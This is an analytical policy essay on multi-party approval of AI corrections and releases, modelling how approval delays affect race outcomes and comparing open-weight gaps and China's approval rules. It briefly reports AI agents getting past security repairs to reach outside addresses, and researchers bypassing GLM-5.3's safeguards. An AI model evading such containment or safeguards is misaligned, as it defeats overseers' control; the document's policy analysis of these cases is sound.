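Some corrections to general AI models would fit this scheme well because they are narrow and easy to reverse. A developer could get advance approval to block a newly discovered kind of harmful request, suspend an account, tighten a filter or return to an earlier version that the keyholders had already approved. This could greatly reduce the time users spend waiting for corrections. Suppose a developer makes 50 corrections a year and each waits eight days for approval. Its users then live with 400 fault-days a year, counting each fault separately. If a plan lets 45 of those corrections go ahead without waiting, 40 fault-days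 remain.

Retraining is a harder case. A chatbot has many uses, unlike the stroke software, which has one job and a natural measure of success. Training a chatbot to refuse one request may also change how it answers others. A plan could still cover small retraining runs if it capped the computing power, specified the data and required the model to pass a broad set of tests again. It could not sensibly cover a new model with new abilities, because nobody could describe the change well enough beforehand.

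OpenAI's repairs of 5 and 6 July show how a pre-approved plan can fail even on a narrow fix. Staff removed a shared password, blocked the vulnerable routes and limited the requests agents could make. Any reasonable plan for security fixes would have allowed all of this. The repairs would probably have passed a test on 6 July, too, since the technical report records three failed attempts that day to reach outside addresses through the rebuilt server. Less than two days later, the agents got through by another route. Advance approval should therefore cover installing the repair but should not automatically extend to resuming full operation. For a dangerous system, the protocol could require a period of limited use under close monitoring, during which any keyholder could halt the system again.

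The draft Kill Switch Act includes emergency powers but no procedure for approving urgent corrections that no plan foresaw. Keyholders could let a developer install such a correction immediately, provided the developer notified them within an hour and reversed the change if they later refused it. A developer under commercial pressure would be tempted to call an ordinary upgrade an emergency, so the permission would have to exclude any change that made the model more capable.

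## When is a delay long enough to lose a race?

A delay loses the race if it is longer than the developer's lead. A developer six months ahead could wait five months for approvals and still finish first. But nobody knows in advance when each developer will finish, so even a short delay lowers the leader's chance of winning. How much it does so depends on how soon rivals are likely to finish, and the effect is considerably larger if every new model is delayed.

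### The patent race

Economists studied this problem long before AI in models of patent races, where several firms pursue the same invention and only the first to finish gets the patent. Loury (1979), in *Market Structure and Innovation*, assumed that a firm's research spending determines its rate of success. A firm with a rate of one success per year takes a year on average to finish, but the actual time is random and follows the same exponential distribution as the review times discussed earlier.

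If a developer with rate a and a rival with rate b start together, the developer's chance of finishing first is its share of the combined rate, a/(a + b). This is 50% when the rates are equal.

Now suppose keyholders hold the developer back for a time d while the rival carries on. The chance that the rival does not finish in that time is e^(−bd). If it hasn't finished, its head start has gained it nothing, because under the exponential assumption past work brings the finish no closer. The two are level again, and the developer's chance is once more a/(a + b). To win, the developer needs the rival to miss its chance during the wait and then has to beat it afterwards, so the two probabilities multiply:

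e^(−bd) × a/(a + b).

Here is the developer's chance of winning against one equal rival. The first two delays are the approval times from the earlier example with five keyholders.

| Delay | Each takes 5 years on average | 1 year | 3 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 days (any 3 of 5) | 49.8% | 48.9% | 45.8% |
| 23 days (all 5, in parallel) | 49.4% | 46.9% | 38.9% |
| 1 month | 49.2% | 46.0% | 35.8% |
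| 3 months | 47.6% | 38.9% | 18.4% |
| 6 months | 45.2% | 30.3% | 6.8% |

Requiring all five keyholders to agree lowers the developer's chance of winning by less than one percentage point when the finish is years away, and by 11 points when it is probably a few months away. The drop is also larger with more rivals, since any of them may finish during the wait. If the developer and four rivals each finish at an average rate of one a year, the developer starts with a 20% chance of winning, and a one-month delay cuts it to 14%.

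A developer can make up for some of this by working faster. If the rival finishes at an average rate of once a year, the developer must work 19% faster to restore even odds after a one-month delay, and 79% faster after three months. Beyond about eight months, no speed is enough, because the rival has probably finished already.

The model's weak point is that it leaves out any lead one side already has. One way to add a lead is to assume the follower cannot finish during the first six months. With equal rates of one a year, the leader wins 70% of the time. Losing one of the six months to a review lowers this to 67%, losing five lowers it to 54%, and losing all six lowers it to 50%.

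Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has argued that democracies can slow AI development only by as much as American companies lead Chinese projects, as Bauschard (2026) recounts in *The Race to What?*. This popular rule of thumb treats any delay up to the length of the lead as safe. If finishing dates are random, however, each month of delay lowers the leader's chance of winning, and a delay as long as the lead leaves it with even odds.

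### One lag, or a slower pace

If research continues during a one-month review, the model and its successor each reach customers a month late, but the lag doesn't grow. A review at release usually has this effect.

A delay sets a developer back further when the next round of work has to wait for approval. Suppose a leader develops a new model every four months, then waits a month for approval each time. It now takes five months to make four months of progress, which is 80% of its former speed. A rival that works at the leader's former pace without waiting gains one month every five, so a six-month lead is gone after 30 months.

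How long the lead lasts depends heavily on the approval rule. If any three of five keyholders can approve, the wait is eight days, the leader keeps 94% of its speed, and its lead lasts about eight years. If all five must approve in sequence, the wait is 50 days, the leader's speed falls to 71%, and its lead lasts 20 months. The same wait slows the leader more when development cycles are shorter. With a new model every two months and a one-month wait, the leader runs at two-thirds speed and loses its lead in 18 months.

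These figures assume that the leader's speed doesn't affect the follower's. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *How to pace the US frontier*, point out that slowing American companies would also slow Chinese ones, which would have worse algorithms to steal and weaker models to distill from (distilling means training a model on a stronger model's outputs). If half of the follower's progress came from the leader, slowing the leader to 80% of full speed would slow the follower to 90%. The six-month lead would then last five years instead of two and a half.

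Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposes a law that would make developers wait, initially for perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a significantly more capable AI model to improve future ones. Anthropic has voluntarily adopted a 14-day wait. It is also delaying the pretraining of its next model, the first and largest stage of training, by at least six weeks, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI: Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’*.

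Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, modeled the setback these waits would cause if they applied throughout the coming acceleration.

| Delay | Full automation of AI research | Automation of nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 60 to 90 days before each model's use in research | about 2 months later | about 3.5 to 5 months later |
| 14 days before each model's use in research | about 2 weeks later | about 4 weeks later |

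These are medians of wide distributions, and the estimate for the longer wait rests on the generous assumptions that the wait starts in January 2027 and covers every incremental improvement. The first milestone slips by roughly one waiting period and the later one by nearly two, so the rule at first delays progress by a fixed amount and then gradually slows its pace. In the same model, the six-week pretraining delay postpones dangerous capabilities by only two or three days because other research continues, though Lifland thinks this estimate is slightly too low.

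A cap on computing power slows a developer much more. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) estimates that allowing developers to spend only 15% of their computing power on new capabilities would delay an intelligence explosion, a runaway period of AI improving AI, by about a year. *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* (elifland and romeo, 2026) argues that a cap slows research immediately, while a deployment lag has longer-term benefits.

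A waiting period would also let keyholders review the model while the developer already had to wait. In the earlier example, all five would answer within 60 days about 99% of the time. If the law already imposed a 60-day wait on internal use, and the keyholders received the model on the first day of that wait, their approval would add almost no delay unless one of them refused.

### What a month is worth

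How much a month's lag matters depends partly on how much a rival improves in that time. One measure is algorithmic efficiency, the amount of computing a developer needs to train a model of a given ability. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) estimates that this efficiency improves about sixfold a year. At that rate, a developer whose algorithms are a month behind needs 16% more computing to match its rival (6^(1/12) ≈ 1.16). A developer three months behind needs 57% more, and one six months behind needs nearly two and a half times as much.

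Ho and colleagues placed 179 models on a single scale of capability, using 1,324 scores from 38 benchmarks. They estimated how much capability extra computing adds from three families of Llama models, Meta's open-weight models, because models within a family share a training recipe and differ mainly in the amount of computing used. They attributed the improvement that computing could not explain to better algorithms. On average, capability rose by 0.168 points for each unit increase in the natural logarithm of computing, while better algorithms added 0.297 points a year. Dividing 0.297 by 0.168 gives 1.77, and e^1.77 is about 6, so a year of better algorithms raised capability about as much as a sixfold increase in computing.

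The yearly gain is very uncertain. Depending on the family, it could be anywhere from nothing to fiftyfold, or 0% to 39% a month. Looking only at the models with the best algorithms, instead of the most capable ones, raises the central estimate to ninefold a year, or 20% a month. Progress used to be slower. Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, found that the computing needed to match a 2012 image classifier halved every 16 months until 2019. At that rate, about 4% a month, a three-month delay set a developer back less than a one-month delay does now.

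The sixfold figure may already be too low for the leading developers. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the best recent evidence, though Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative. The redactions include METR's estimates of algorithmic progress, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The published estimate is that benchmark scores have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Including all developers' models lowers the estimate to 1.4.

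On Ho and colleagues' scale, the most capable models improved by 0.55 points a year, with a little over half of that coming from algorithms. METR is confident that faster growth in training computing did not cause the speedup, so better algorithms have to account for nearly all of it. If total progress has doubled from that baseline, the contribution from algorithms has almost tripled. As a rough estimate, a month of algorithmic progress is then worth about 52% more computing, up from 16%. If total progress is only 1.4 times the baseline, METR's lower figure, a month is worth about 29%. The 52% estimate implies a gain of roughly 150-fold a year, which is hard to believe and probably reflects unreliable measurement as much as the speed of research.

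Another measure is pretraining loss, which tracks how well a model compresses text before the later stages of training. Kaplan (2026) published Anthropic's loss curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* on 4 December, a month after OpenAI released its own. Pretraining loss doesn't depend on reinforcement learning, so a rival could pull ahead in that stage without any change in the curve.

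A delayed developer can also make up lost time with more chips. At a rate of six times the computing per year of delay, ten times the computing makes up about 15 months. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* gives a similar figure of one to two years. Offsetting a month's delay takes 16% more computing, which is expensive but feasible for a company that already has spare chips. A company that has to build a data center first will lose more than a month doing it.

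### When AI speeds up the research

The assumption that competitors advance at constant speeds fits late 2026 poorly. In September, Amodei wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that AI had been advancing drastically faster since roughly the summer, mainly because AI was increasingly able to build the next generation of AI.

If two equal developers both double their research speed every year but one starts a month late, it will reach any fixed finish line a month after the other. The gap in capability between them still grows, because each month contains more progress than the last. After a year the gap is about two months of progress at the original speed, and after two years it is about four.

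The lag itself grows only if being behind slows a developer down. This could happen if the leader's better model attracted more customers and the leader spent the revenue on more chips. It could also happen if the approval rule kept the developer from using each new model in its own research.

The second effect is smaller than it looks, because researchers still have the previous model while they wait. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a formula in which software progress is proportional to labor^0.55 × computing^0.45. Suppose the old model lets researchers do ten times as much work as they could alone, and the new one fifteen times. During a one-month wait, research runs at (10/15)^0.55, or 80%, of the speed the new model would allow, so the developer loses about six days of progress. If researchers had no AI at all, it would lose about three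 weeks. The earlier calculation, in which the leader makes no progress for one month in five, therefore fits a ban on further training much better than a ban on using the newest model.

Researchers disagree about how much AI will accelerate AI research. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argues that if AI has doubled Anthropic's overall rate of progress, it must have sped up the researchers' own work roughly tenfold. This is because progress also depends on chips for experiments, and easy ideas run out sooner when people find them faster. If gains of that size lead to even better models, a month's lead could become enormous. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that METR found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year.

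That scenario needs AI's contribution to grow faster than new ideas become harder to find. It also needs enough chips to test the ideas, and the discoveries have to stay secret. METR guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, but Tadepalli puts the share below 50% after counting the growth in computing for research. If Tadepalli is right, a developer that loses a month but keeps its chips loses less of its speed. Parrack (2026) goes further in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, arguing that extra computing power speeds up research more as AI improves, because more chips can run more AI researchers. A delayed developer with far more chips than its rivals could then recover.

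### What the winner gets

In Loury's model, firms compete for a single prize and the loser gets nothing, so a delay costs a firm the prize multiplied by the reduction in its chance of winning. If the prize is $100 billion and two firms each have a success rate of one a year, a one-month delay costs about $4 billion and a six-month delay about $20 billion. If the winner instead gets $60 billion and the loser $40 billion, only the $20 billion difference depends on who is first, and the one-month delay costs $0.8 billion.

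Han, Lenaerts and colleagues (2021), in *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development*, model a race with both kinds of reward. Two teams split a benefit in each round of development in proportion to their speed, and the first to finish also takes a final prize. A team 1.5 times as fast as its rival gets 60% of each round's benefit. In the paper's main example, 100 rounds are worth 4 each and the final prize is worth 10,000, so the slower team gets about 1.5% of the total. If the rounds were worth 10,000 altogether and the final prize 400, it would get about 38%. Much of the disagreement about how much a careful developer stands to lose is about which of these cases AI resembles.

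The AI business so far looks more like the second. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, estimates that OpenAI's revenue has been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's tenfold. At those rates, the faster-growing company could start with a third of its rival's revenue and catch up in about a year, so an early market lead can disappear quickly. Amodei says Anthropic has many times given up revenue or large parts of its commercial lead for its mission. Investors did not seem alarmed by the 14-day wait. Parekh reports that Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading on the news, though one morning's trading is weak evidence.

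Even a temporary loss can be large in a market growing this fast. If revenue grows tenfold a year, a company that is always one month behind on the same curve earns about 17% less at any date.

Winning is also worthwhile only if the system works. In Han and colleagues' model, a disaster can wipe out everything a risk-taking team has gained. Suppose a developer thinks its system has an 80% chance of being safe, and losing the race is worth nothing to it. A one-month review that lowers its chance of winning from 50% to 46% is worthwhile if it raises the chance that the system is safe to at least 87%. A six-month review is not worthwhile, since even certain safety would not make up for the lower chance of winning. These assumptions are too narrow if a rival's unsafe system would also harm the developer.

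The prize is harder to define in a race between countries. Anthropic argues that the countries leading in AI can shape the rules and norms that govern it. Governments negotiate such rules and norms over years, so a one-month delay probably makes little difference. Amodei's greater fear is that projects linked to the Chinese Communist Party could "militarily dominate democracies", for example with AI-driven drones.

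Bauschard replies that a lead matters militarily only when it changes what one side can do to the other. A better model does not produce drones without factories, minerals and trained crews. If a weapon takes two years to build, a six-month lead in models will probably have vanished before the weapon is ready. But an attacker could launch a cyberattack within days, and a defender a month behind might be unable to stop it. A delay could then be very damaging, but only if the attacker's advantage also worked outside a benchmark and survived the other side's countermeasures.

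A very large lead can provoke a rival to act. Bauschard cites a 2025 FP Analytics report warning that if Beijing believed American companies were close to human-level AI, it might move against Taiwan or disrupt the American effort before the advantage became durable. In that case, a delay that gave up some of the lead would also reduce that danger.

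## How far behind are the rivals, and are they free of approval rules?

In early December 2026, the best open-weight model was Chinese and about three months behind the best commercially available closed model. Other estimates from 2026 range from two to eight months. Chinese developers also need approval. Beijing has required them to register public AI services since 2023, but its rules don't cover training or internal use.

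### The measured gaps

The three-month figure comes from Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), which uses an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis that puts old and new models on one scale. For each open-weight model, Raschka found the first day a closed model on public sale had reached the same score. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, scored 337. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that score 64 days before Moonshot published Kimi's weights on 4 November. By 3 December the lag had grown to 93 days, only because another 29 days had passed without a better open-weight model. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

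A lag measured this way grows by a day every day and drops when the follower releases something new. It also depends on what counts as a release. Willison (2026) reports in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* that customers could already use the model on Moonshot's own servers on 23 October. Counting from that date cuts the lag at launch to 52 days.

Edwards and Emberson (2026), in *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months*, compared models on the research group Epoch AI's own index of general ability. They found that open models lagged the best closed models by an average of four months between January and May 2026. Epoch's previous estimate, from October 2025, was three months.

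The gap is wider in hacking. GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, performed in October at the level closed models had reached six to seven months earlier, according to Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, also for Epoch. In July the British government's testers at AISI estimated that two earlier models were four to seven months behind, down from six to ten months through most of 2025 (*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*). CAISI, the US Commerce Department's testing center, gave the longest recent estimate, putting DeepSeek V4 Pro eight months behind after testing it in April.

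| Date (2026) | Measured by | Follower | Ability tested | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April | CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Five fields, some tests private | 8 months |
| May | Edwards and Emberson | Best open-weight models since January | General | 4 months |
| July | AISI | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro | Hacking | 4–7 months |
| October | Barry | GLM-5.3 | Hacking | 6–7 months |
| December | Raschka | Kimi K3.1 Pro | General | 3 months |
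| December | Raschka | Amazon Ergo | General | 6 months |

### Why the estimates differ

Most of the disagreement is about which tests to use. The tracking site *How far behind is open-source AI?* put DeepSeek V4 Pro 2.2 months behind on another Artificial Analysis index, and DeepSeek's own results implied a lag of about two months. AISI found a lag of five months on short hacking tasks. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, the model did worse than a Claude model seven months older, which was not the best model of its time.

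CAISI uses a method borrowed from school examinations, which gives each model an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ. It assumes that the model solves the task with probability 1/(1 + e^(−(θ − δ))), so a model whose ability equals the difficulty succeeds half the time. CAISI finds the values that best fit the results, weighting cyber, software engineering, science, abstract reasoning and mathematics equally. It then rescales them so that 200 extra points triple the odds of success. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 999 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. On a task that Opus 4.6 solves half the time, DeepSeek's model would succeed about a quarter of the time.

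DeepSeek's model scored 90% on a public set of graduate-level science questions, against 91% for Opus 4.6. On PortBench, a private CAISI test of rewriting programs in another language, it scored 44% against Opus's 60%. Developers can tune a model to public tests, sometimes unintentionally, because the questions and answers appear in their training data. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks posted on the forum LessWrong, found the same pattern across many models, with a gap of four to six months on public tests and eight to ten on private ones.

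The private tests probably better predict how useful a model will be on unfamiliar work. CAISI is part of a government with a stake in the race, but it committed to its tests before it had the results.

Converting scores into months adds more error. Edwards and Emberson's four-month lag corresponds to eight points on Epoch's index. According to Epoch AI, the best models have gained 14 points a year since September 2024, and at that pace eight points would take nearly seven months. The two estimates differ because progress comes in jumps, and a follower that has not yet matched a large jump can trail by many points even if it is only a few months behind.

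Individual scores are also uncertain. Epoch AI's estimate for Kimi K2.6, an earlier Moonshot model, runs from 148 to 159, which is about nine months of progress at the average pace. Some of that error affects all models alike, so comparisons between two models are more reliable than the width of that range would imply. Still, the difference between a three-month lag and a four-month one doesn't mean much.

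### Models that nobody outside has seen

All of these estimates compare publicly available models. Raschka notes that developers may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. Anthropic had Claude Mythos Preview before announcing it, since a chart in its *When AI builds itself* marks staff access to the model separately from the release.

Followers have unreleased models too, so the real gap exceeds the published one by the extra time the leader holds its models before release. If the leader holds a finished model for ten weeks and the follower for two, the real gap is eight weeks longer, and Raschka's three-month gap becomes nearly five months.

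An approval rule can therefore also distort the published gap. Suppose every American model waits 30 days for review while its developer uses it in-house and continues its research. If nothing else changed, the developers would lose 30 days of sales but keep their technical lead. Kimi's lag on Raschka's chart would still fall from 93 days to 63, and a politician could reasonably but wrongly conclude that the rule had cut America's technical lead by a third. To measure the lead in capability, officials would need dates for internal models, which developers mostly keep secret.

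### How followers catch up

Followers learn from leaders mainly by reading their published research, training on their outputs (distillation) and hiring their staff. An approval delay affects these methods very differently.

Rivals can learn from a release that a technique works, even if the developer doesn't explain it. OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1-preview, in September 2024 without explaining how it was trained. In January 2025 DeepSeek released another reasoning model, R1, with a paper describing its training method, which every other developer could then use. By Raschka's measure, R1 was 130 days behind o1-preview at launch.

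The same paper describes how DeepSeek distilled R1 into smaller models by training them on about 800,000 examples, most of them produced by R1. A 32-billion-parameter model trained this way solved 72.6% of the problems from a 2024 mathematics competition. When DeepSeek instead trained a model of the same size by large-scale reinforcement learning, in which the model finds successful methods by trial and error, it solved 47%. DeepSeek was copying its own model, but a rival can do the same with anyone's model if it can collect enough answers. In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and a third Chinese company, MiniMax, of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic also said that MiniMax moved nearly half of its traffic to a new Anthropic model within 24 hours of its release.

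If that account is right, delaying the release would have delayed MiniMax as well. Suppose a follower needs three months of access to a model to match it. If keyholders delay the release by one month, the follower matches the model four months after it was ready instead of three. The leader loses a month of sales but keeps its three-month lead over that follower. A rival that makes its own discoveries gains a full month on the leader, and most rivals fall somewhere between these two cases.

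Rivals can avoid almost all of the delay by hiring. In December 2025, for example, the Chinese company Tencent appointed Yao Shunyu, a former OpenAI researcher, as its chief AI scientist. A researcher who changes jobs brings knowledge of unpublished methods, including ones that failed, and the new employer does not have to wait for a model's release to get it.

Anthropic's restricted release of Claude Mythos Preview is a partial test of how much withholding a model slows rivals. The model was Anthropic's first that could build sophisticated cyberattacks from start to finish on its own. In April 2026 Anthropic gave it only to trusted defenders, who found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software. By September a rival's model, GLM-5.3, had similarly strong abilities, according to *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), which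 was written for Anthropic. The restriction therefore gave defenders a head start of only about five months.

One reason may be that Anthropic was not the only developer with such a model. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which went on sale in April, both showed one of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had recorded. Nobody has shown that Z.ai learned from either, but a follower that distills can use whichever leading model is available. A delay therefore slows followers much less when only one leading developer has to wait.

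Price also affects how much a follower gains from a delay. At the developers' advertised prices, AISI estimated that one long simulated attack cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. If an older model can already do a customer's task, the customer has a reason to switch to the cheaper supplier whether or not the leader's next model is late. Leaders can charge more for tasks that only the newest models can do, and the newsletter Interconnects AI argues that closed models keep adding to these tasks. A one-month delay postpones those sales, but a follower three months behind has no comparable model to sell during that month.

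### How fast the frontier is moving

A three-month gap represents more progress when the leaders speed up. The main outside evidence on their speed is still METR's November 2026 assessment of Anthropic. Bot Mutiny reports that METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff working at the company for eleven weeks. They held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, training computation, headcount and the use of AI. METR took no payment, but it had free use of Anthropic's models, mostly for analyzing the data.

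METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. Other reasonable ways of analyzing the benchmark data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9 times. METR's estimate is lower when it includes other developers' models. It suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated its models' ability, or that Anthropic may tune its models less closely to benchmarks than its competitors do.

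Anthropic's public and private accounts of how much AI has sped up its research differ. In August the company said publicly that the speedup was considerable but less than double. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below two and allowed that the real figure might exceed it. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in that version. Anthropic also reported publicly that its engineers each produced eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as they used to, but it concedes that this cruder measure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity.

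If the frontier now moves at twice its old speed, a follower that stays three months behind must have doubled its speed too. Moonshot seems to have managed this so far. Its Kimi K3 was 95 days behind when the weights came out in the summer, and K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind in November. Two releases from one company are too few to establish a trend, but they don't suggest that the leader is pulling away. Moonshot may be using AI to speed up its research or learning from the leaders' latest models.

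Anthropic seems to worry that disclosing information could help its rivals. It told METR that its redactions were meant to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Outside approvers would need to see much of the same information, so an approval rule could help rivals through leaks as well as delay.

### China's approval system

China has had approval rules for generative AI since 15 August 2023, when its Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services took effect. The usual objection to approval rules, which assumes a rival that can release whatever it likes, therefore does not fit China. A company that offers the mainland public a service that could shape opinion or mobilize people must pass a security assessment and file its algorithm with the authorities. In practice, this covers any general chatbot. The Cyberspace Administration of China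 (CAC), the internet regulator, runs the process through its provincial and national offices.

The company first tests itself against a technical standard published in February 2024, which has since become a national standard. The standard requires a bank of at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 kinds of risk, from subversion and ethnic hatred to copyright infringement. The model must refuse at least 95% of a sample of questions it should not answer and no more than 5% of a sample it should answer, so a company can't pass by making its chatbot refuse everything. Officials then review the file and try the model themselves. An app built on a model that has already passed needs only a simpler local registration.

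Approval can be slow. Baidu unveiled its chatbot Ernie Bot on 16 March 2023 and opened it to the public five and a half months later, on 31 August. For most of that time, though, Baidu was waiting for the rules to take effect. In 2024 an employee of an AI company in Hangzhou told the Financial Times that its model had failed the first time for reasons that were not very clear, and that the whole process took months. The rules on filing algorithms give officials 30 working days once the paperwork is complete, but the Interim Measures set no deadline for the security assessment. By the end of 2024 the CAC had registered 302 services.

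A Chinese developer put a model on sale 52 days after the American model it matched, which would have been impossible if each new model had to wait five months. Three features of the rules probably explain why Moonshot and others kept pace. The Interim Measures exempt research, internal use and services not offered to the mainland public, so a company can train its next model, use it in-house and sell it abroad without waiting. Registration also applies to the service, and the technical standard calls for the company to repeat the assessment itself after a major update, so a registered chatbot can change models without starting the process again. Finally, foreign developers can download published weights whether or not Chinese consumers can use the chatbot.

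Amazon does not need the CAC's approval for an American product like Ergo, yet Ergo is three months further behind the frontier than Kimi. Approval rules are therefore not the main thing that decides who is close to the frontier. Computing power, talent and how much a company invests in open-weight models probably matter more.

### Beijing considers tighter limits

In the summer of 2026, China considered limiting foreign access to its best AI models. The Commerce Ministry met with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai over a month to discuss the limits, according to The News International's *China may restrict access to its most advanced AI models* (2026), which cites Reuters. The talks included models the companies had not yet released, according to China Economic Review's *Beijing weighing up curbing overseas access to top Chinese AI models* (2026). The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing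 overseas access to China’s top AI models* (2026) reports that the talks also covered tougher penalties for stealing AI technology, and that American models such as Mythos had added to officials' concern.

Fedasiuk, of the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, predicted on 1 October that China's most powerful models were unlikely to stay freely downloadable (*The Looming Closure of China’s AI Frontier*). A month later, Moonshot still published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, then the best Chinese open-weight model. If Beijing closes off such models, Ergo or a successor will become the best model anyone can download, and the open-weight gap will roughly double without any Chinese developer slowing down. Chinese companies would lose foreign customers, but they could keep using and improving the models at home.

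Chinese developers also set some limits themselves. According to Maier's *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (2026), which draws on the company's launch post, Moonshot measured the model's ability to write working cyberattacks and reduced it before publishing the weights. This took time and removed a capability, but the model was still closer to the frontier at release than its predecessor had been. Z.ai did much less with GLM-5.3. Fasano and colleagues used simple techniques to get past its safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time.

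### How much China's example proves

The case of GLM-5.3 shows that China's approval system is only a limited comparison for multi-party approval. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) has mainly reviewed content, especially what chatbots say about politics. A keyholder worried about cyberattacks or loss of control would need longer and more difficult tests, and would have to examine models before any public launch.

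The approvals also all come from one government. Seven agencies issued the Interim Measures together and several enforce them jointly, but all answer to the same Communist Party leadership, which can settle a dispute or speed up approval for a favored company. Independent keyholders have nobody above them who can do that, so China's experience is weak evidence about how long five of them would take.

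Chinese developers have also mostly been followers, and a follower can use the wait for approval to study what the leader has just released, whereas a leader delayed as long has less to copy. No one can observe how close Chinese developers would be to the leader without the rules, particularly since American chip limits also hold them back.

Under the Interim Measures, a Chinese company that finds its model producing illegal content must promptly stop the output, fix the model, for example by further training, and report to the authorities. The Measures don't require it to get anyone's agreement before installing the fix, so they provide no evidence about the effects of the most burdensome kind of approval, approval for corrections.

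## Why do many argue that careful developers would be outpaced?

The argument that approval rules would let rivals overtake careful developers has five premises.

1. Getting several parties to approve a model takes time.
2. Rivals do not wait.
3. Leads are short, so the delay is enough to lose one.
4. The leader gains lasting power or profit.
5. A less careful leader is worse for everyone.

If approval takes time, rivals keep going and leads are short, the careful developer falls behind. This matters to the public only if the winner keeps something valuable or does more harm than the loser would have done. Someone who gives each of these five premises an independent 80% chance of being true should put the chance that all five are true at about a third (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). But most of the premises are matters of degree, and a large enough prize can justify worrying about even a small chance of losing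 it.

### Does approval take much time?

Supporting this premise requires an estimate of how many days approval adds to the testing a developer would do anyway, but its best-known statement doesn't include one. OpenAI's Sam Altman told a Senate committee on 8 May 2025 that making developers vet their systems before release would be "disastrous" for the industry, according to Tech Policy Press' *Sam Altman Testifies at US Senate Hearing on AI Competitiveness*. In Coconote's machine transcript, he was asked how much it would harm "winning the race for AI" if America copied the EU and created a "heavy-handed prior approval" process. Altman said he wanted "sensible regulation that does not slow us down".

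The question assumed a race and a clumsy regulator, so his answer is weak evidence about a quick review with a deadline. The comparison with Europe was also imprecise, since the AI Act does not require developers to get official approval before releasing general-purpose models.

Altman has taken other positions. In 2023 he proposed a licensing agency for powerful AI that could revoke developers' licenses. In *A Live Look at the Senate AI Hearing*, thezvi guesses that by 2025 Altman was representing his business and fitting in with a new political mood. In September 2026 Altman called the government's voluntary review of OpenAI's forthcoming Astra model a "productive process", according to Axios' *Altman raises stakes on government scrutiny as AI advances* (2026). He had some experience of government review by then, but he also had good reason to be polite about the reviewers while his company's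 model was under review.

At the 2025 hearing, the cloud company CoreWeave made a more specific complaint about permits for power supplies and data centers. In written testimony printed in the U.S. Senate's *Senate Hearing 119-143*, it warned that "every month of delay represents lost ground" and objected to multiple reviews in sequence. Critics of model approval could make the same objection, since reviewing in sequence more than doubled the wait in the earlier example with five keyholders, but the testimony doesn't show how long it takes to review a model.

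The legal scholar Gilad Abiri disputes the assumption that safety rules slow developers much. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) argues that clear rules reduce uncertainty and attract investment. It cites a 2017 review of research on environmental regulation, which found generally small effects on competitiveness and some evidence that rules encouraged cleaner technology. These findings count against the claim that all regulation is ruinous, but they are less relevant to approval delay, because research on pollution rules mostly concerns the cost of meeting a standard rather than what a developer loses while a finished model awaits approval.

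### Will rivals press on?

Evidence for this premise has to cover both the rules rivals face now and how they would react. China's approval system, for instance, does not cover training or internal use. Abiri adds that Beijing loosened the system before it took effect. The final Interim Measures of July 2023 dropped the draft's blanket licensing requirement and an unrealistic demand for accuracy, but kept security assessments and strict content rules. Another legal scholar, Angela Huyue Zhang, argues that this leniency may give Chinese companies a short-term advantage over American and European ones.

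Chinese officials thus seem to have accepted a version of the same argument. Abiri's title refers to the result, in which each country drops its safeguards because it expects the other to do so. If that is right, China is moving fast partly because the United States is, and its current speed is a poor guide to what it would do if the United States slowed down. China might slow down too, or it might use the chance to take the lead.

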